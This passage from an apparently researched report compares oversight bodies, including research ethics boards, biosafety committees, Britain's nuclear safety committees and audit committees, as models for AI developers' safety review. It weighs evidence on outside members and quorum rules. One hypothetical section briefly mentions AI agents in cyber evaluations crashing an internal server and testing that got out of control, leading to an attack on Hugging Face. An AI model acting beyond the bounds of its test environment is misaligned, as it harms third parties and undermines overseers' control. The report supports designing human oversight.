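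The department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) interprets "affiliated" broadly, to include part-time employees, students, members of a governing board, and consultants, whether paid or unpaid. A former student or a patient can be unaffiliated, and paying someone to serve on the IRB doesn't make them affiliated. By this definition, every member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would be affiliated, because they are all directors of the nonprofit that controls the company.

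The non-scientist member can be an employee. The FDA's *Institutional Review Boards Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that this member should have little or no scientific or medical training, which rules out nurses and pharmacists. Boards have often used lawyers, clergy and ethicists. A developer that copied the rule could give the seat to one of its own lawyers, who would hardly be independent.

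IRB members can't take part in reviewing a study in which they have a conflicting interest, except to give information the board asks for. At a hospital this might exclude the cardiologist running the trial, but if a developer's staff own shares, it could exclude almost all of them, since a major release affects the value of those shares. The FDA confirms that a board can lose its quorum when conflicted members leave the room. A developer would have to decide how large a shareholding counts as a conflict, or fill most of the seats with outsiders.

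An IRB can invite experts to help review a study beyond its members' knowledge, but these experts can't vote. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group uses outside experts in the same way, though an IRB also has an outside member who votes.

### The unaffiliated member can stay at home

An IRB can review a study at a meeting only if a majority of its members attend, including at least one non-scientist. Approval takes a majority of those present. The FDA and OHRP's joint *Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings* (2017) confirms that a board without a non-scientist has no quorum, however many scientists attend. If the only non-scientist leaves during the meeting, voting has to stop.

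Neither agency's quorum rule mentions the unaffiliated member, and the FDA states that this member doesn't need to attend every meeting. On a board of five, three hospital employees can therefore hold a valid meeting if one of them is, for example, the chaplain, and two of the three can approve a study while the board's only outsider is absent. The chair doesn't have to be there either, according to *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance for us to be able*, a guide from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences. The Energy Department's version had the same quorum rule in January 2025, according to FindLaw's copy of *IRB functions and operations* from the Code of Federal Regulations.

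Because of this gap, adding a member to a board can make its outside member's attendance optional. The FDA lets one person fill both the unaffiliated seat and the non-scientist seat. If a retired teacher from the town fills both and the other members are all staff scientists, the board can't meet without her. If the hospital then adds its chaplain as a second non-scientist, the board looks more diverse but can meet without the teacher.

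Regulators and accreditors have partly closed the gap. The FDA won't accept a board whose unaffiliated members are all frequently absent, and it notes that many boards have appointed more than one. AAHRPP, which accredits research protection programmes, expects at least one unaffiliated member to be "generally present". An institution can meet that standard by requiring an unaffiliated member for a quorum or by showing that the member attended, for example, ten of 12 meetings. The standard is reasonable for a board that reviews studies every month, but a developer might make only a few major releases a year. Its outside member could miss the review of the most dangerous one and still have a good attendance record.

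The chair or an experienced member can approve certain minimal-risk studies without a meeting, as well as minor changes to studies the board has already approved, but only the full board can refuse a study. Developers update their models constantly, so they would need a similar shortcut, but they would also be tempted to call a large update a minor change.

The rules on records would be easier to copy. An IRB's minutes must show how many members voted for, voted against and abstained, and summarise disputed issues and how the board resolved them. Recording only "passed unanimously" is a breach. The institution must also keep a list of members that gives each one's relationship to it, such as employee, stockholder or unpaid consultant. But the FDA's rules don't require boards to open their records to the public. A researcher whose study one board has refused may also take it to another, though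 the second board should see the first one's reasons. Some boards are businesses paid by the sponsors of studies, which creates a separate problem.

### Animal-care and biosafety committees

Committees that oversee animal research also reserve seats for outsiders. Under federal animal welfare rules, the chief executive of a research facility appoints a chair and at least two other members, according to the eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*. Institutions that follow the Public Health Service's policy need at least five members, as in Eastern Illinois University's *Structure of the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*. Both the rules and the policy require at least one unaffiliated member. An outsider can thus make up a third of a three-member committee, but the facility's chief executive chooses every member.

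The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, sets a stricter test for its own animal-care committees. NIH (2025) requires the unaffiliated member to represent the general community's interest in how the institution treats animals, and excludes anyone who has ever used laboratory animals. Even a retired mouse researcher with no connection to NIH can't take the seat. The agency seems to recognise that people who have done animal research may find it easier to accept. Like the General Medical Council's rule that lay members must never have been on its register, this test suits lay seats better than expert ones.

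Institutional biosafety committees review work with recombinant and synthetic genetic material, such as adding a gene to a virus. Under the NIH Guidelines, some experiments need the committee's approval before they start. According to a self-assessment tool from NIH (2014), a committee needs at least five members who can together judge the risk to public health and the environment, and at least two of them must have no other affiliation with the institution. The charter of UNT Health, a university in Texas, uses the same numbers, and its two outsiders represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. The university's vice president for research appoints members to three-year terms and can reappoint them indefinitely.

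Biosafety committees deal with the kind of harm that most resembles AI risk. A microbe that escapes from a laboratory could infect neighbours who never agreed to the risk, whereas people in a drug trial normally consent and can read about the dangers first. The neighbours' lack of consent is a good reason to have more than one outside seat. It is harder to identify the people an AI model could harm, since anyone with a computer may be exposed to its effects, and two residents of the developer's home city would not represent them especially well.

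### Britain's nuclear safety committees

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Britain. The standard licence has 36 conditions, reproduced in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). Condition 13 requires the operator to set up a nuclear safety committee and ask its advice on matters that affect safety. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, published in March 2026, explains how inspectors should apply the condition and gives essentially the same version of the condition's text.

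Condition 13 requires the operator to appoint at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of its operation. At least five members must attend each meeting, including at least one independent member. The IRB regulations don't require an outside member to attend. Employees on the committee can send deputies, but ONR doesn't want deputies counted towards the quorum. The committee can give advice only at a properly constituted meeting, so managers can't collect members' opinions one at a time and present them as the committee's view.

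Under ONR's test of independence, members aren't independent if they benefit, or are likely to benefit, from the operator in any way other than their committee fees. Employees, directors, contractors and consultants therefore don't count as independent. Retired staff may sit on the committee, but not as its only independent member. People whose firm works for the operator can qualify only if effective barriers inside the firm separate them from that work.

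The test is weaker for corporate groups, because ONR allows staff of a sister company to serve as independent members. Under the same rule, an engineer from Google's cloud business could be an independent member at Google DeepMind. ONR expects a balance of members that keeps the committee genuinely independent, but inspectors must judge what that balance is.

Senior managers choose the members in consultation with the committee's chair. The operator must then send ONR each member's name, qualifications, current posts and experience, and remove anyone ONR objects to. ONR also has to approve the committee's terms of reference and any later change to them, so managers can't narrow the committee's job on their own. Managers can change the more detailed procedures beneath the terms of reference without ONR's approval, as long as the procedures don't contradict the approved terms.

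Despite this protection, the committee can't stop anything. ONR insists that it remain purely advisory, and inspectors check that its terms don't require it to "agree, endorse or approve" anything. Responsibility for safety stays with the operator. This makes some sense, because managers who need a committee's approval may start to substitute it for their own judgement. Schuett and colleagues had a similar worry about ethics boards at AI companies.

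The committee's influence comes mainly from the operator's duty to report to the regulator, ONR. The operator must send ONR a full and accurate record of every committee meeting within 14 days. If it intends to reject any of the committee's advice, even in part, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. ONR also expects the operator to record those reasons in the minutes of the board or management meeting where it made the decision, and to share them with the committee's chair, who passes them on to the members.

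"Advice" here covers only points that, if ignored, could seriously harm nuclear safety or breach the licence. The operator can reject anything less serious without notifying anyone, so a committee under pressure could present a serious objection as a minor comment. ONR would still receive the minutes, which should include any differences of professional opinion, but an inspector would have to recognise that the comment was serious.

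Operators can also adopt a faster procedure for urgent safety proposals, which are most likely to arise after an incident on the site. The committee must consider the procedure and ONR must approve it before the operator can use it. In an emergency, the operator consults as many members as it practicably can, including an independent one where possible. It informs ONR and takes the matter to a proper meeting as soon as possible. ONR doesn't allow operators to use this procedure for "operational or commercial convenience".

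ONR wants the committee to look at staff cuts, outsourcing, safety culture and the operator's governance as well as individual proposals, and it can order an operator to refer a particular matter to the committee. At OpenAI, by contrast, nobody outside the company knows who decides which issues reach the board committee.

ONR warns its inspectors that a committee can comply with condition 13 without being effective. The condition guarantees that outsiders attend but not that they improve decisions. Inspectors can read the committee's minutes or sit in on a meeting to see whether members challenge the people presenting.

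### Audit committees of listed companies

An audit committee is a group of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act set requirements for these committees. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* then directed stock exchanges not to list any company that breaks them. Losing its listing would hurt a company far more than a fine under California's SB 53.

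Every member of a listed company's audit committee must be an independent director. If a company has no audit committee, the whole board counts as one and every director must be independent, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. The rule doesn't need to reserve a place for an outsider in the quorum, because any member who attends is already independent.

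The SEC's test excludes people affiliated with the company, such as those who control it. Under the text in the eCFR, a member also can't accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company or its subsidiaries, directly or indirectly, except for serving on the board and its committees. A professor who earns $300,000 as a director can pass, but she fails if she also takes $5,000 to advise the company's engineers.

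The example shows a limit of the fee test, which depends on what a director is paid for, not how much. A director can pass it while relying on a large board fee, which is a reason to keep the chief executive happy. The test also doesn't cover a director's shares, which makes some sense for an audit committee, because directors who own shares generally want to know whether the profits are real. On a safety committee, the same shares would give them a reason to approve a profitable release. A developer that borrowed the audit test for its safety committee would have to add a limit on shareholdings.

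The stock exchanges have their own tests of director independence, which can be stricter than the SEC's but not weaker. Nasdaq's tests are in its Rule 5605, which also implements the SEC's requirements, according to Securities Law Blog's *Drill Down On NASDAQ Audit Committee Requirements*. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia are listed, so they already have directors who have passed such tests. They could easily adopt the same tests for the "independent committee" they promised in the White House accord, which would give "independent" a meaning that outsiders can check.

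Audit committees also have powers that don't depend on management's goodwill. According to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Listing Standards for Audit Committees*, the committee selects and oversees the company's independent auditor and can hire its own advisers. The rules also provide for funding to pay the auditor and advisers, and for procedures to handle complaints about the company's accounting.

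The right to hire advisers may be the most useful rule for AI developers to copy. Directors who suspect that a test was badly designed could pay a security firm to repeat it. The firm might hope for more work from the company, but it would be much less dependent on it than the employees OpenAI must lend to its Foundation.

### The rules compared

| Committee | Minimum size | Required outside members | Must one attend? | What the committee does |
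|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional review board | 5 | 1 unaffiliated | No, but a non-scientist must | Approves studies, requires changes or refuses |
| Animal-care committee | 3 under the animal welfare rules, 5 under the Public Health Service policy | 1 unaffiliated | Not in the membership rules | Assesses the animal programme, facilities and procedures |
| Institutional biosafety committee | 5 | 2 unaffiliated | Not in the membership rules | Approves certain experiments before they start |
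| Nuclear safety committee | 7 | 1 independent | Yes, among at least 5 members | Advises the operator, and the regulator hears of rejected advice |
| Audit committee | None in the SEC rule | All members independent | Yes, since all are independent | Chooses and oversees the auditor, hires advisers |

### The nuclear rule applied to a model release

Suppose a country copied condition 13 into its AI law and set up a regulator with ONR's role. A developer there plans to release a model. Its seven-member committee consists of five employees, a professor of computer security and a retired judge. The regulator has rejected another candidate, who was being paid to advise the company on its data centres.

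If the judge is ill when the committee meets, four employees and the professor still make a quorum. If the professor is also ill, there is no quorum even if all five employees attend.

Staff report that the company's monitoring catches 95% of attempts to misuse the model. The professor asks how long the test conversations were. They lasted a few minutes, whereas customers will be able to leave the model working alone all day. The committee advises a three-week delay so that staff can test longer tasks.

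The chief executive can still release the model on Friday, but she must first tell the regulator that she intends to reject the advice and explain why. The true reason may be that the company's main rival launches next week, but few people would want to tell a regulator that. She can't use the urgent procedure because a rival's launch is a commercial problem. She might be able to use it if criminals were exploiting a flaw in the current model and the new one fixed it.

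The condition works less well when releases happen quickly. If the chief executive decides on Thursday evening to release a model the next morning, a letter sent that night probably counts as "as soon as practicable", and the minutes could arrive more than a week later. Nuclear plants take years to build and modify, and ONR can forbid some steps without its consent, so it has the time and power to respond. An AI version would need a waiting period between the letter and the release, perhaps five working days, and a regulator that could extend it. Otherwise the letter would mainly be useful as evidence after an accident.

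At OpenAI, the closest equivalent to a nuclear safety committee is the Safety Advisory Group, which also only advises. Condition 13 would require the group to have at least one independent member, who would have to attend for a meeting to count. Leadership would have to bring the group every matter that the rules require the group to consider, and the regulator would learn whenever the chief executive overruled it. The Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, so turning it into an advisory committee on the nuclear model would weaken it.

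Condition 13 could also have applied to the testing that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator with ONR's powers could have ordered developers in advance to consult their committees before restarting any test that had got out of control. Before OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations, an independent member would then have heard that agents had crashed an internal server. The committee might still have advised OpenAI to go ahead, particularly if staff had described the crash as a minor fault they had already fixed.

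## Do outside members change what committees decide?

The evidence that outside members change what committees decide is mixed. In the early 1990s, large American companies whose audit committees had a majority of independent directors published accounts that looked less suspicious than those of companies without such a majority. Lay members of research ethics boards mainly improve consent forms. Public members of state medical boards had no detectable effect on how often the boards disciplined doctors.

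None of the studies behind these findings assigned people to committees at random. An ideal experiment would add an outsider to 50 of 100 similar committees, send all 100 the same cases and compare the decisions. Researchers have instead compared committees that already differed in other ways, watched meetings, or asked members what they contribute. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat used random assignment, but it concerned how auditors are chosen and paid.

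The studies also differ in whether they measure decisions, outcomes or trust. When a research board reviews a drug trial, refusing the trial is a decision, the number of patients spared harm is an outcome, and the public's confidence in the board's approvals is trust. An outside member could change one of these without changing the others. For example, they could lead the board to refuse more trials without protecting any patients, if the additional trials were safe.

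### What lay members do on research ethics boards

Institutional review boards often call their non-scientist and unaffiliated members "community members".

Lidz, Simon and colleagues observed 17 meetings at large medical research centres and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other people for *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012). Boards usually assign each study to a primary reviewer, who reads the file closely and leads the discussion, and sometimes to a second and third reviewer. Community members seldom served as primary reviewers and were hesitant to do so. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in those roles. But when they had no assigned role in a study, they took a much greater part in the discussion.

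The subjects lay members raised also depended on their role. As assigned reviewers, they were more likely than others to focus on confidentiality. When they weren't assigned reviewers, they concentrated on what the consent form told participants. Lidz and colleagues concluded that they offered a non-scientist's view of the study more than they represented any community. Giving lay members a bigger formal role evidently doesn't make them more active, perhaps because an assigned reviewer has to follow the science, while anyone can point out that a consent form is confusing.

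Most members of these boards are fairly quiet, whatever their background. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) studied meetings at eight of the 25 American medical centres with the most federal research funding. Chairs and primary reviewers contributed a lot to the discussion of each study and the other members contributed little, so the paper suggests that smaller boards might do the job equally well. A community member who is rarely the primary reviewer is therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to being an outsider.

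In two studies, most lay members said their main role was working on consent forms. For *The roles and experiences of nonaffiliated and non-scientist members*, Sengupta and Lo (2003) approached 20 randomly selected boards and interviewed 32 lay members by telephone from the 11 that took part. Of these members, 94% named simplifying consent forms as their main contribution. In *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, a survey of boards at the National Institutes of Health, nearly three-quarters of the non-scientists who replied considered the consent document their primary duty.

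In Sengupta and Lo's sample, 88% had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists on their board, even though they had served for 8.4 years on average and 72% held advanced degrees. By contrast, the non-scientists at NIH felt that other members listened to them, according to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* (2023). This may be because NIH runs its meetings better, but the samples are small and the surveys asked different questions.

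Members' survey answers may also differ from their behavior. An earlier survey by Rothstein and Phuong found that unaffiliated members were less likely than physicians and nurses to rate confidentiality as very important. In the meetings that Lidz and colleagues observed, community members assigned to a study raised confidentiality more often than other reviewers did. This is a reason to put more weight on the observations, although the findings don't contradict each other, since the surveys and observations covered different people.

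### Do they sway approvals?

Chairs can report whether lay members ever change a result, though their memories are not a count of votes. For *Institutional Review Board Community Members* (2012), Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, contacted the leaders of 60 boards and interviewed 46 people from 34 institutions for about two hours each. Only one of the 46 was a non-scientific member, so the study mostly describes how the people who run boards see their outside members.

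One chair said that his committee gave community members' opinions extra weight when deciding whether to postpone a study or ask for minor changes. If they found the consent form unclear, the committee postponed the study, which delayed the researchers but gave participants a form they could read. But he said that other committees at his institution did less to empower their community members. Outsiders on those committees had the same seats under the same federal rules, so their influence seems to have depended on who ran the meeting.

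Boards also disagreed about who counted as a community member. One community member was her board's former administrator and managed the office of a research company whose studies the board reviewed. Another was a retired research director. Boards tended to find such people by word of mouth. If many "community members" are former insiders, comparing them with other members will understate the effect of a real outsider.

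None of these studies compares the approvals of boards with and without community members. Such a comparison would be difficult in the United States, because federal rules already reserve a seat for a community member. A researcher could compare boards with one outsider to boards with four, but the institutions that recruit four probably also care more about ethics in other ways. *Aligning clinical research ethics* cites a 2011 review that found 43 studies with evidence on how American academic boards work, but says that few studies have examined the boards' structure and function closely. It adds that researchers know even less about private and for-profit boards, which most resemble a committee inside a company.

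### When two committees read the same proposal

Committee decisions can be so inconsistent that the effect of one member is hard to see. In *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) had a second committee review 150 research proposals that another committee had already reviewed. The two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated, and the second committee approved most of the proposals that the first had rejected. The reviews also found serious faults in 61% of the proposals, such as poor research design, weak justification for using animals or unclear text.

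If both committees had been good at recognising bad proposals, they would have tended to reject the same ones, so at least one must have been responding largely to something else, such as its members' tastes or who happened to attend. The second committee may also have known less about the laboratory and its staff. Plous and Herzog didn't test the effect of outside members, but federal rules require an unaffiliated member on animal-care committees, and that requirement evidently isn't enough to make the committees' decisions consistent.

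The inconsistency also makes it harder to study the effect of outside members. Suppose committees refuse 20% of proposals more or less at random, and an outsider raises this to 25%. A researcher would need about 1,100 proposals reviewed with the outsider and another 1,100 reviewed without her to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. No frontier developer makes enough major releases for a researcher to detect a difference of that size in its refusal rate.

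A developer could test whether outside members change decisions by giving the same Capabilities Report to two panels, one with outside members and one without, and comparing their conclusions and reasons. This would be expensive, and both panels would need the same access to dangerous results, but their reasons would be informative even if the company did it only once.

### Public members of medical boards

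State medical boards license American doctors and discipline those who break the rules, so researchers can count their decisions. The boards disciplined only about 0.06% of doctors a year in the mid-1960s and 0.14% in 1981. The rate then rose eightfold by the mid-1990s, as boards began to add members who weren't doctors.

This may not be due to the new members, because over the same period the boards also got more money, better staff and easier access to information about doctors, and the public became much more critical of them. Law and Hansen (2010), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, tried to separate these influences using data on 65 boards from 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003.

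They compared each board with itself over time. If one state's board went from 10% outsiders to 30% and another's stayed the same, the method tests whether discipline rose more in the first state than in the second. This removes the influence of anything permanent about a state, such as a strong medical lobby, and of anything that affected the whole country in a given year. They also controlled for changes in income, politics and managed health care within each state.

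The share of outside members had no statistically significant effect on total disciplinary actions, licences removed, licences restricted or other penalties. By contrast, one more full-time employee per 1,000 doctors was associated with 0.28 more disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors a year, about 4% of the average, and one more board member per 1,000 doctors was associated with 1.14 more.

Boards that became independent of the state government also disciplined more doctors, by 1.66 actions per 1,000, or 23.5% of the average. A board counted as independent if it could decide cases without consulting another part of the government, whether or not its members were doctors. The estimate comes entirely from boards that moved between full independence and partial supervision, since the four purely advisory boards stayed advisory throughout.

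As a check, Law and Hansen tested whether a board's current features "predicted" its disciplinary record in earlier years. The features did not, which makes it less likely that some older trend caused both. This is better evidence of cause than a simple comparison between states, though the states still chose when to change their boards and may have had reasons that the data don't include.

The result for public members is weaker than it seems because no board had a majority of outsiders, and on most boards they held between 10% and 30% of the seats. Law and Hansen understood that boards usually needed near-unanimity to decide a case, which might have given even a small minority some influence, but they had no data on voting rules. The study also had only four years of data, so it could have missed a modest effect. It provides little evidence about bodies where outsiders hold half the seats,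 as they do at the General Medical Council.

Dolan and Urban (1983) had found the opposite, that boards with more non-physician participation disciplined doctors more often between 1960 and 1977. Law and Hansen suggest that doctors faced little outside scrutiny in those years, whereas by the 1990s insurers, patients and journalists were watching them, which gave boards run by doctors a strong reason to punish bad doctors. Dolan and Urban also didn't compare each board with itself over time. When Law and Hansen dropped this comparison, they too found a positive effect for one category of penalty, so some of Dolan and Urban's result may reflect permanent differences between states.

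If the scrutiny explanation is right, outside members matter most when nobody else is scrutinizing a committee's decisions. In the 1990s, insurers reviewed individual medical decisions, often with the records in front of them. AI developers get plenty of attention from journalists and politicians, but few people outside a developer can review a release decision that closely. A safety review body may therefore be more like a medical board of the 1960s than one of the 1990s, though a single disputed result from the 1960s is weak evidence for how much its outside members would matter.

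The finding about independence from government complicates the case for having outsiders supervise review bodies. A developer's committee might act more often if it could decide without asking the chief executive, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't do. But the comparison between a chief executive and a state health department is loose, because the department doesn't profit when a bad doctor keeps his licence. Both medical studies also count punishments, which doesn't show whether boards punish the right doctors. Allensworth and Gallagher found several legal articles on medical discipline, but none dealt directly with how to design the regulator.

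### Independent directors and company accounts

An audit committee's job is closer to a safety review body's, because both check work that their own company did and wants approved. Researchers usually can't see an audit committee's decisions, so they look for signs of manipulation in the company's accounts.

When a company ships goods in December and gets paid in February, it normally counts the income in December. Accountants call such gaps between reported profit and cash "accruals". Many accruals involve judgement, such as how many customers will never pay, and managers can use that judgement to make a year look better or worse than it was. Researchers estimate what accruals a company should have, given its sales growth, its buildings and equipment, and the pattern in its industry. They treat any difference between that estimate and the actual accruals as abnormal. A large abnormal figure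 suggests manipulation but doesn't prove it, since the estimate may fit an unusual company badly.

In *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management*, Klein (2002) found that companies with more independent audit committees or boards had smaller abnormal accruals. When a company's board or audit committee became less independent, its abnormal accruals rose sharply.

Klein (2000), the working paper behind the article, describes an earlier version of the analysis in more detail. That version used 687 observations of large American companies from 1991 to 1993, excluding banks and other financial firms. Abnormal accruals were larger where independent directors did not make up a majority of the audit committee. They were no smaller where the committee was entirely independent than at the other companies, although the stock exchanges had just started to require full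 independence, with a few exceptions. Abnormal accruals were also larger where the chief executive sat on the committee that set executive pay.

About 87% of the audit committees in Klein's sample had an independent majority, so the main comparison depends on roughly 90 observations without one. In the simplest version of the test, the result also disappeared when Klein moved the cutoff from 50% to 40% or 60%. The 50% cutoff may matter because a majority can win votes, or the result may be fragile. Fragility would also explain why the working paper and the published article differ on whether independence matters across the whole range or mainly at the halfway point.

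Klein's evidence is correlational. The finding about companies that lost independent directors is more persuasive than a comparison between different companies, because it compares each company with itself over time. However, a chief executive who planned to make the accounts look better than they should might get rid of independent directors first. Their departure would then be a result of the plan, and forcing him to keep them might improve the accounts less than Klein's correlation would imply.

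A legal requirement can also change less than it appears to. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the exchange rules that followed it required American companies to have more independent directors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) explains that some companies complied without replacing anyone, because their existing directors met the new definition. The signatories of the White House accord could do this even more easily, since the accord doesn't define "independent".

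### Independent directors and company performance

Studies of profits are much less favourable to outsiders. *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) scored each board by subtracting the fraction of insiders from the fraction of independent directors. A board of 12 with eight independent directors, two executives and two people with other ties to the company would score 0.5. The study used 1991 board data for 934 large American companies and financial results from 1985 to 1995. Companies with higher scores performed no better than the others.

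Bhagat and Black found that companies with low profits tended to make their boards more independent. If struggling companies appoint outsiders, outsiders will look bad in a comparison of companies even when they help. Bhagat and Black's data covered a long enough period to check whether the new directors later improved performance, and they found no evidence of improvement. Enron collapsed even though 11 of its 14 directors were independent.

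Later work suggests that the answer depends on the period. *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2013), which covered 1998 to 2007, found that companies with more independent boards had worse operating results before 2002 and better ones afterwards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002, may have made independent directors more effective. It may also have changed which companies had them, because even healthy companies now had to appoint them, so having many became less of a sign of trouble. But *The changing nature of corporate board activity* found that after the act, directors did more of their work without insiders present, with no apparent gain in value.

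In a survey of research on boards, Hermalin and Weisbach explain why such correlations are hard to interpret. Some companies may have the wrong board for their circumstances, in which case the correlation shows what would happen if they changed it. Or each company may already have a board that suits it, and some other feature of the company may affect both its board and its performance. In that case, neither a correlation nor the lack of one shows what a new rule would do.

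One study in this literature, *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (Fich and Shivdasani, 2006), measures something close to a decision, namely how much more likely a chief executive was to lose the job when the company did badly. It called a board busy if most of its outside directors sat on three or more boards. Boards that were independent but busy responded to poor performance no differently from boards dominated by insiders. Share prices tended to rise when busy outside directors left.

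This is also an association and may not be causal, because busy directors may end up at particular kinds of company. But the explanation is plausible, and the same problem could arise at AI developers, because suitable experts are scarce and several companies may want the same ones. An expert who reviews releases for three developers while running a university department could pass every test of independence and still not have time to find mistakes. She would also know the secrets of three competitors, which is another reason for companies to limit how many seats she holds.

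### Why the accounts can improve when profits don't

Klein's result is compatible with Bhagat and Black's because better monitoring doesn't necessarily raise profits. Suppose an audit committee stops managers from adding $20 million of doubtful income to a profit of $500 million. The accounts are more accurate, but the reported profit is about 4% lower than it would have been, and the company's products are unchanged. Researchers who looked only at profits would either miss the committee's success or count it as a failure.

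Profits also depend on many decisions that independent directors have little influence over, such as what to build and whom to hire. Directors who are good at catching misstated accounts may be worse at advising on strategy, because they know the business less well, and the two effects on profits could cancel out.

A threshold effect would also reconcile the two results. In Klein's sample, 74% of companies already had boards with a majority of independent directors. If most of the benefit comes from reaching a majority, then comparing a board that is 60% independent with one that is 80% independent will show little difference, and most large companies fall in that range.

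The findings on accounts are more relevant to safety review than those on profits, because a safety committee is not meant to raise profits, and one that never cost its company money would be suspicious. But accountants have detailed rules about what counts as income, and an outside auditor has usually checked the books before the audit committee sees them. A director with little technical knowledge can ask why the company departed from a rule. Tests for dangerous AI abilities change with almost every model, so outside members of a safety committee often have no settled rule to ask about.

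### Does the public trust a committee more with outsiders on it?

The studies differ in how close they come to showing that outside members caused anything, and in what they measured.

| Study | What it examined | What it measured | Does it show that outsiders caused a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidz and colleagues | 17 ethics board meetings, plus interviews | Who took part and on what subjects | No, it describes behaviour |
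| Klitzman | 46 interviews, mostly with people who run boards | Opinions and recollections | No |
| Plous and Herzog | 150 proposals, each reviewed by two committees | Decisions | No, it didn't vary who sat on the committees |
| Law and Hansen | 65 medical boards in four years | Decisions to discipline doctors | Fairly good evidence on cause, but no effect detected |
| Klein | 687 observations of large companies | Outcomes, through abnormal accruals | No, an association |
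| Bhagat and Black | 934 large companies | Outcomes, through financial performance | No association to explain |
| Fich and Shivdasani | Companies with busy and less busy boards | Decisions to replace chief executives, and outcomes | No, an association |

None of these studies measured public trust. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of researchers and unaffiliated members. *Awareness of Medical Professionals Regarding Research Ethics in a Tertiary Care Hospital* (2023) reports that 48% of medical researchers surveyed in Riyadh supported having an unaffiliated, non-medical member on an ethics board, one of the less popular ideas in the questionnaire. It also cites a survey in which 88% of unaffiliated members agreed that non-scientists help make research more accountable to the public. Researchers have some reason to dislike extra scrutiny, and unaffiliated members have some reason to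 think well of their own role, so neither figure is much evidence of what patients think.

*Community Day at the IRB*, by Luthardt, Evans and colleagues, describes a half-day programme in which Johns Hopkins University tried to build trust by letting residents of East Baltimore see its ethics board at work. Many people there distrust medical research. The organisers hypothesised that people who understood what the board did would feel more confident that researchers valued them. The programme tested openness only, as the visitors had no say in the board's decisions. A developer could try something similar by showing visitors how its committee reviews a model that is already on sale, without revealing anything dangerous.

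An experiment on trust in outside members wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could tell several thousand people about the same approved AI release and randomly vary how they describe the committee: employees only, employees plus an outside member who can block a release, or employees plus an outside member who can only give advice. If both kinds of outsider raised trust equally, companies would have little reason to give outsiders any power, and critics who call such seats window dressing would have a strong argument.

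### Independent experts and lay members

The company studies offer the best evidence for independent experts, since independent directors generally know something about business. They support giving these experts a majority more strongly than giving them a single seat, and they suggest that experts need enough time to do the work. The medical boards' results suggest that experts also need staff. On this evidence, a developer that adds one busy professor to a committee of six employees, without staff to help her check the tests, shouldn't expect many decisions to change. But no study separates the effects of independence from those of expertise, so a knowledgeable insider might do nearly as well on some tasks.

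There is less evidence on lay members, and most of it concerns consent forms. A lay member is useful there because she is untrained, so if she can't understand the form, a patient probably can't either. The closest task at an AI developer would be checking what the company tells customers and the public about a model's risks. A lay member could notice, for instance, that a warning about leaving the model to work unsupervised makes sense only to programmers.

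These studies don't show whether lay members are good at deciding how much risk the public should bear, though they also seem a natural choice for that job. Ethics boards are supposed to weigh a study's risks against its benefits, but their lay members report mostly editing. That may be because scientists dominate the discussion, or because the boards never asked them for anything else. The argument for giving lay members this decision at a developer is based on principle, and it would still hold if studies found that they usually agree with the experts.

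None of these studies examined a frontier developer's committee. The most direct evidence about such committees is still Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's committee twice formally asked for a delay. Nobody knows whether a committee of employees would have done the same, given the same test results.

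## What quorum and voting rules stop outside members from being bypassed?

Suppose a developer's safety review body has six insiders and three outsiders. Its charter sets a quorum of five and approves releases by a majority of those present. If none of the outsiders can attend, five insiders can meet and validly approve a release with three votes. The charter could instead require a majority of all members, an option that Schuett and colleagues mention. That would raise the requirement from three votes to five, but the six insiders could still provide those votes without any outsider's support.

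### Adding rules one at a time

The simplest fix is to require at least one outsider to be present. Britain's nuclear safety committees have this rule, but American research boards don't. The outsider then hears the evidence, can ask awkward questions and knows what her colleagues decided. But four insiders can still outvote her, and whoever schedules the meeting can choose a day when only the most agreeable of the three outsiders can attend.

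Requiring two of the three outside members to attend lets them support each other and makes it harder to schedule a meeting when a sceptic is away. But in a meeting of five, the three insiders can still outvote the two outside members.

The charter could go further and require outsiders to outnumber insiders at the meeting. With a quorum of five, the only valid meeting then consists of all three outsiders and two insiders. The outsiders win if they vote together, but the two insiders need only one outsider's vote for a majority. The meeting also can't go ahead if any outsider is absent.

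Attendance rules determine who hears the case, but a consent rule is needed to specify whose agreement the developer must get. If two outsiders must vote yes, a release fails when only one outsider and six insiders support it, even though the vote is seven to two in favour.

If a consent rule requires "a majority of the outside members present", one vote is enough when only one outsider attends. Requiring a fixed number of outside votes avoids this, because absences and abstentions then count against approval. The charter should also bar proxies, or a busy outsider may hand her vote to the chair. Meta's Oversight Board doesn't allow proxy voting, according to Schuett and colleagues.

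### How many outsiders should have to agree?

Suppose that the three outsiders vote independently, that each approves 20% of unsafe releases and 90% of safe ones, and that the insiders approve everything. These rates are invented. The chance that all three outsiders approve an unsafe release is 0.2³, or 0.8%. For at least two, it is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%, and for at least one, it is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. The corresponding figures for a safe release are 72.9%, 97.2% and 99.9%.

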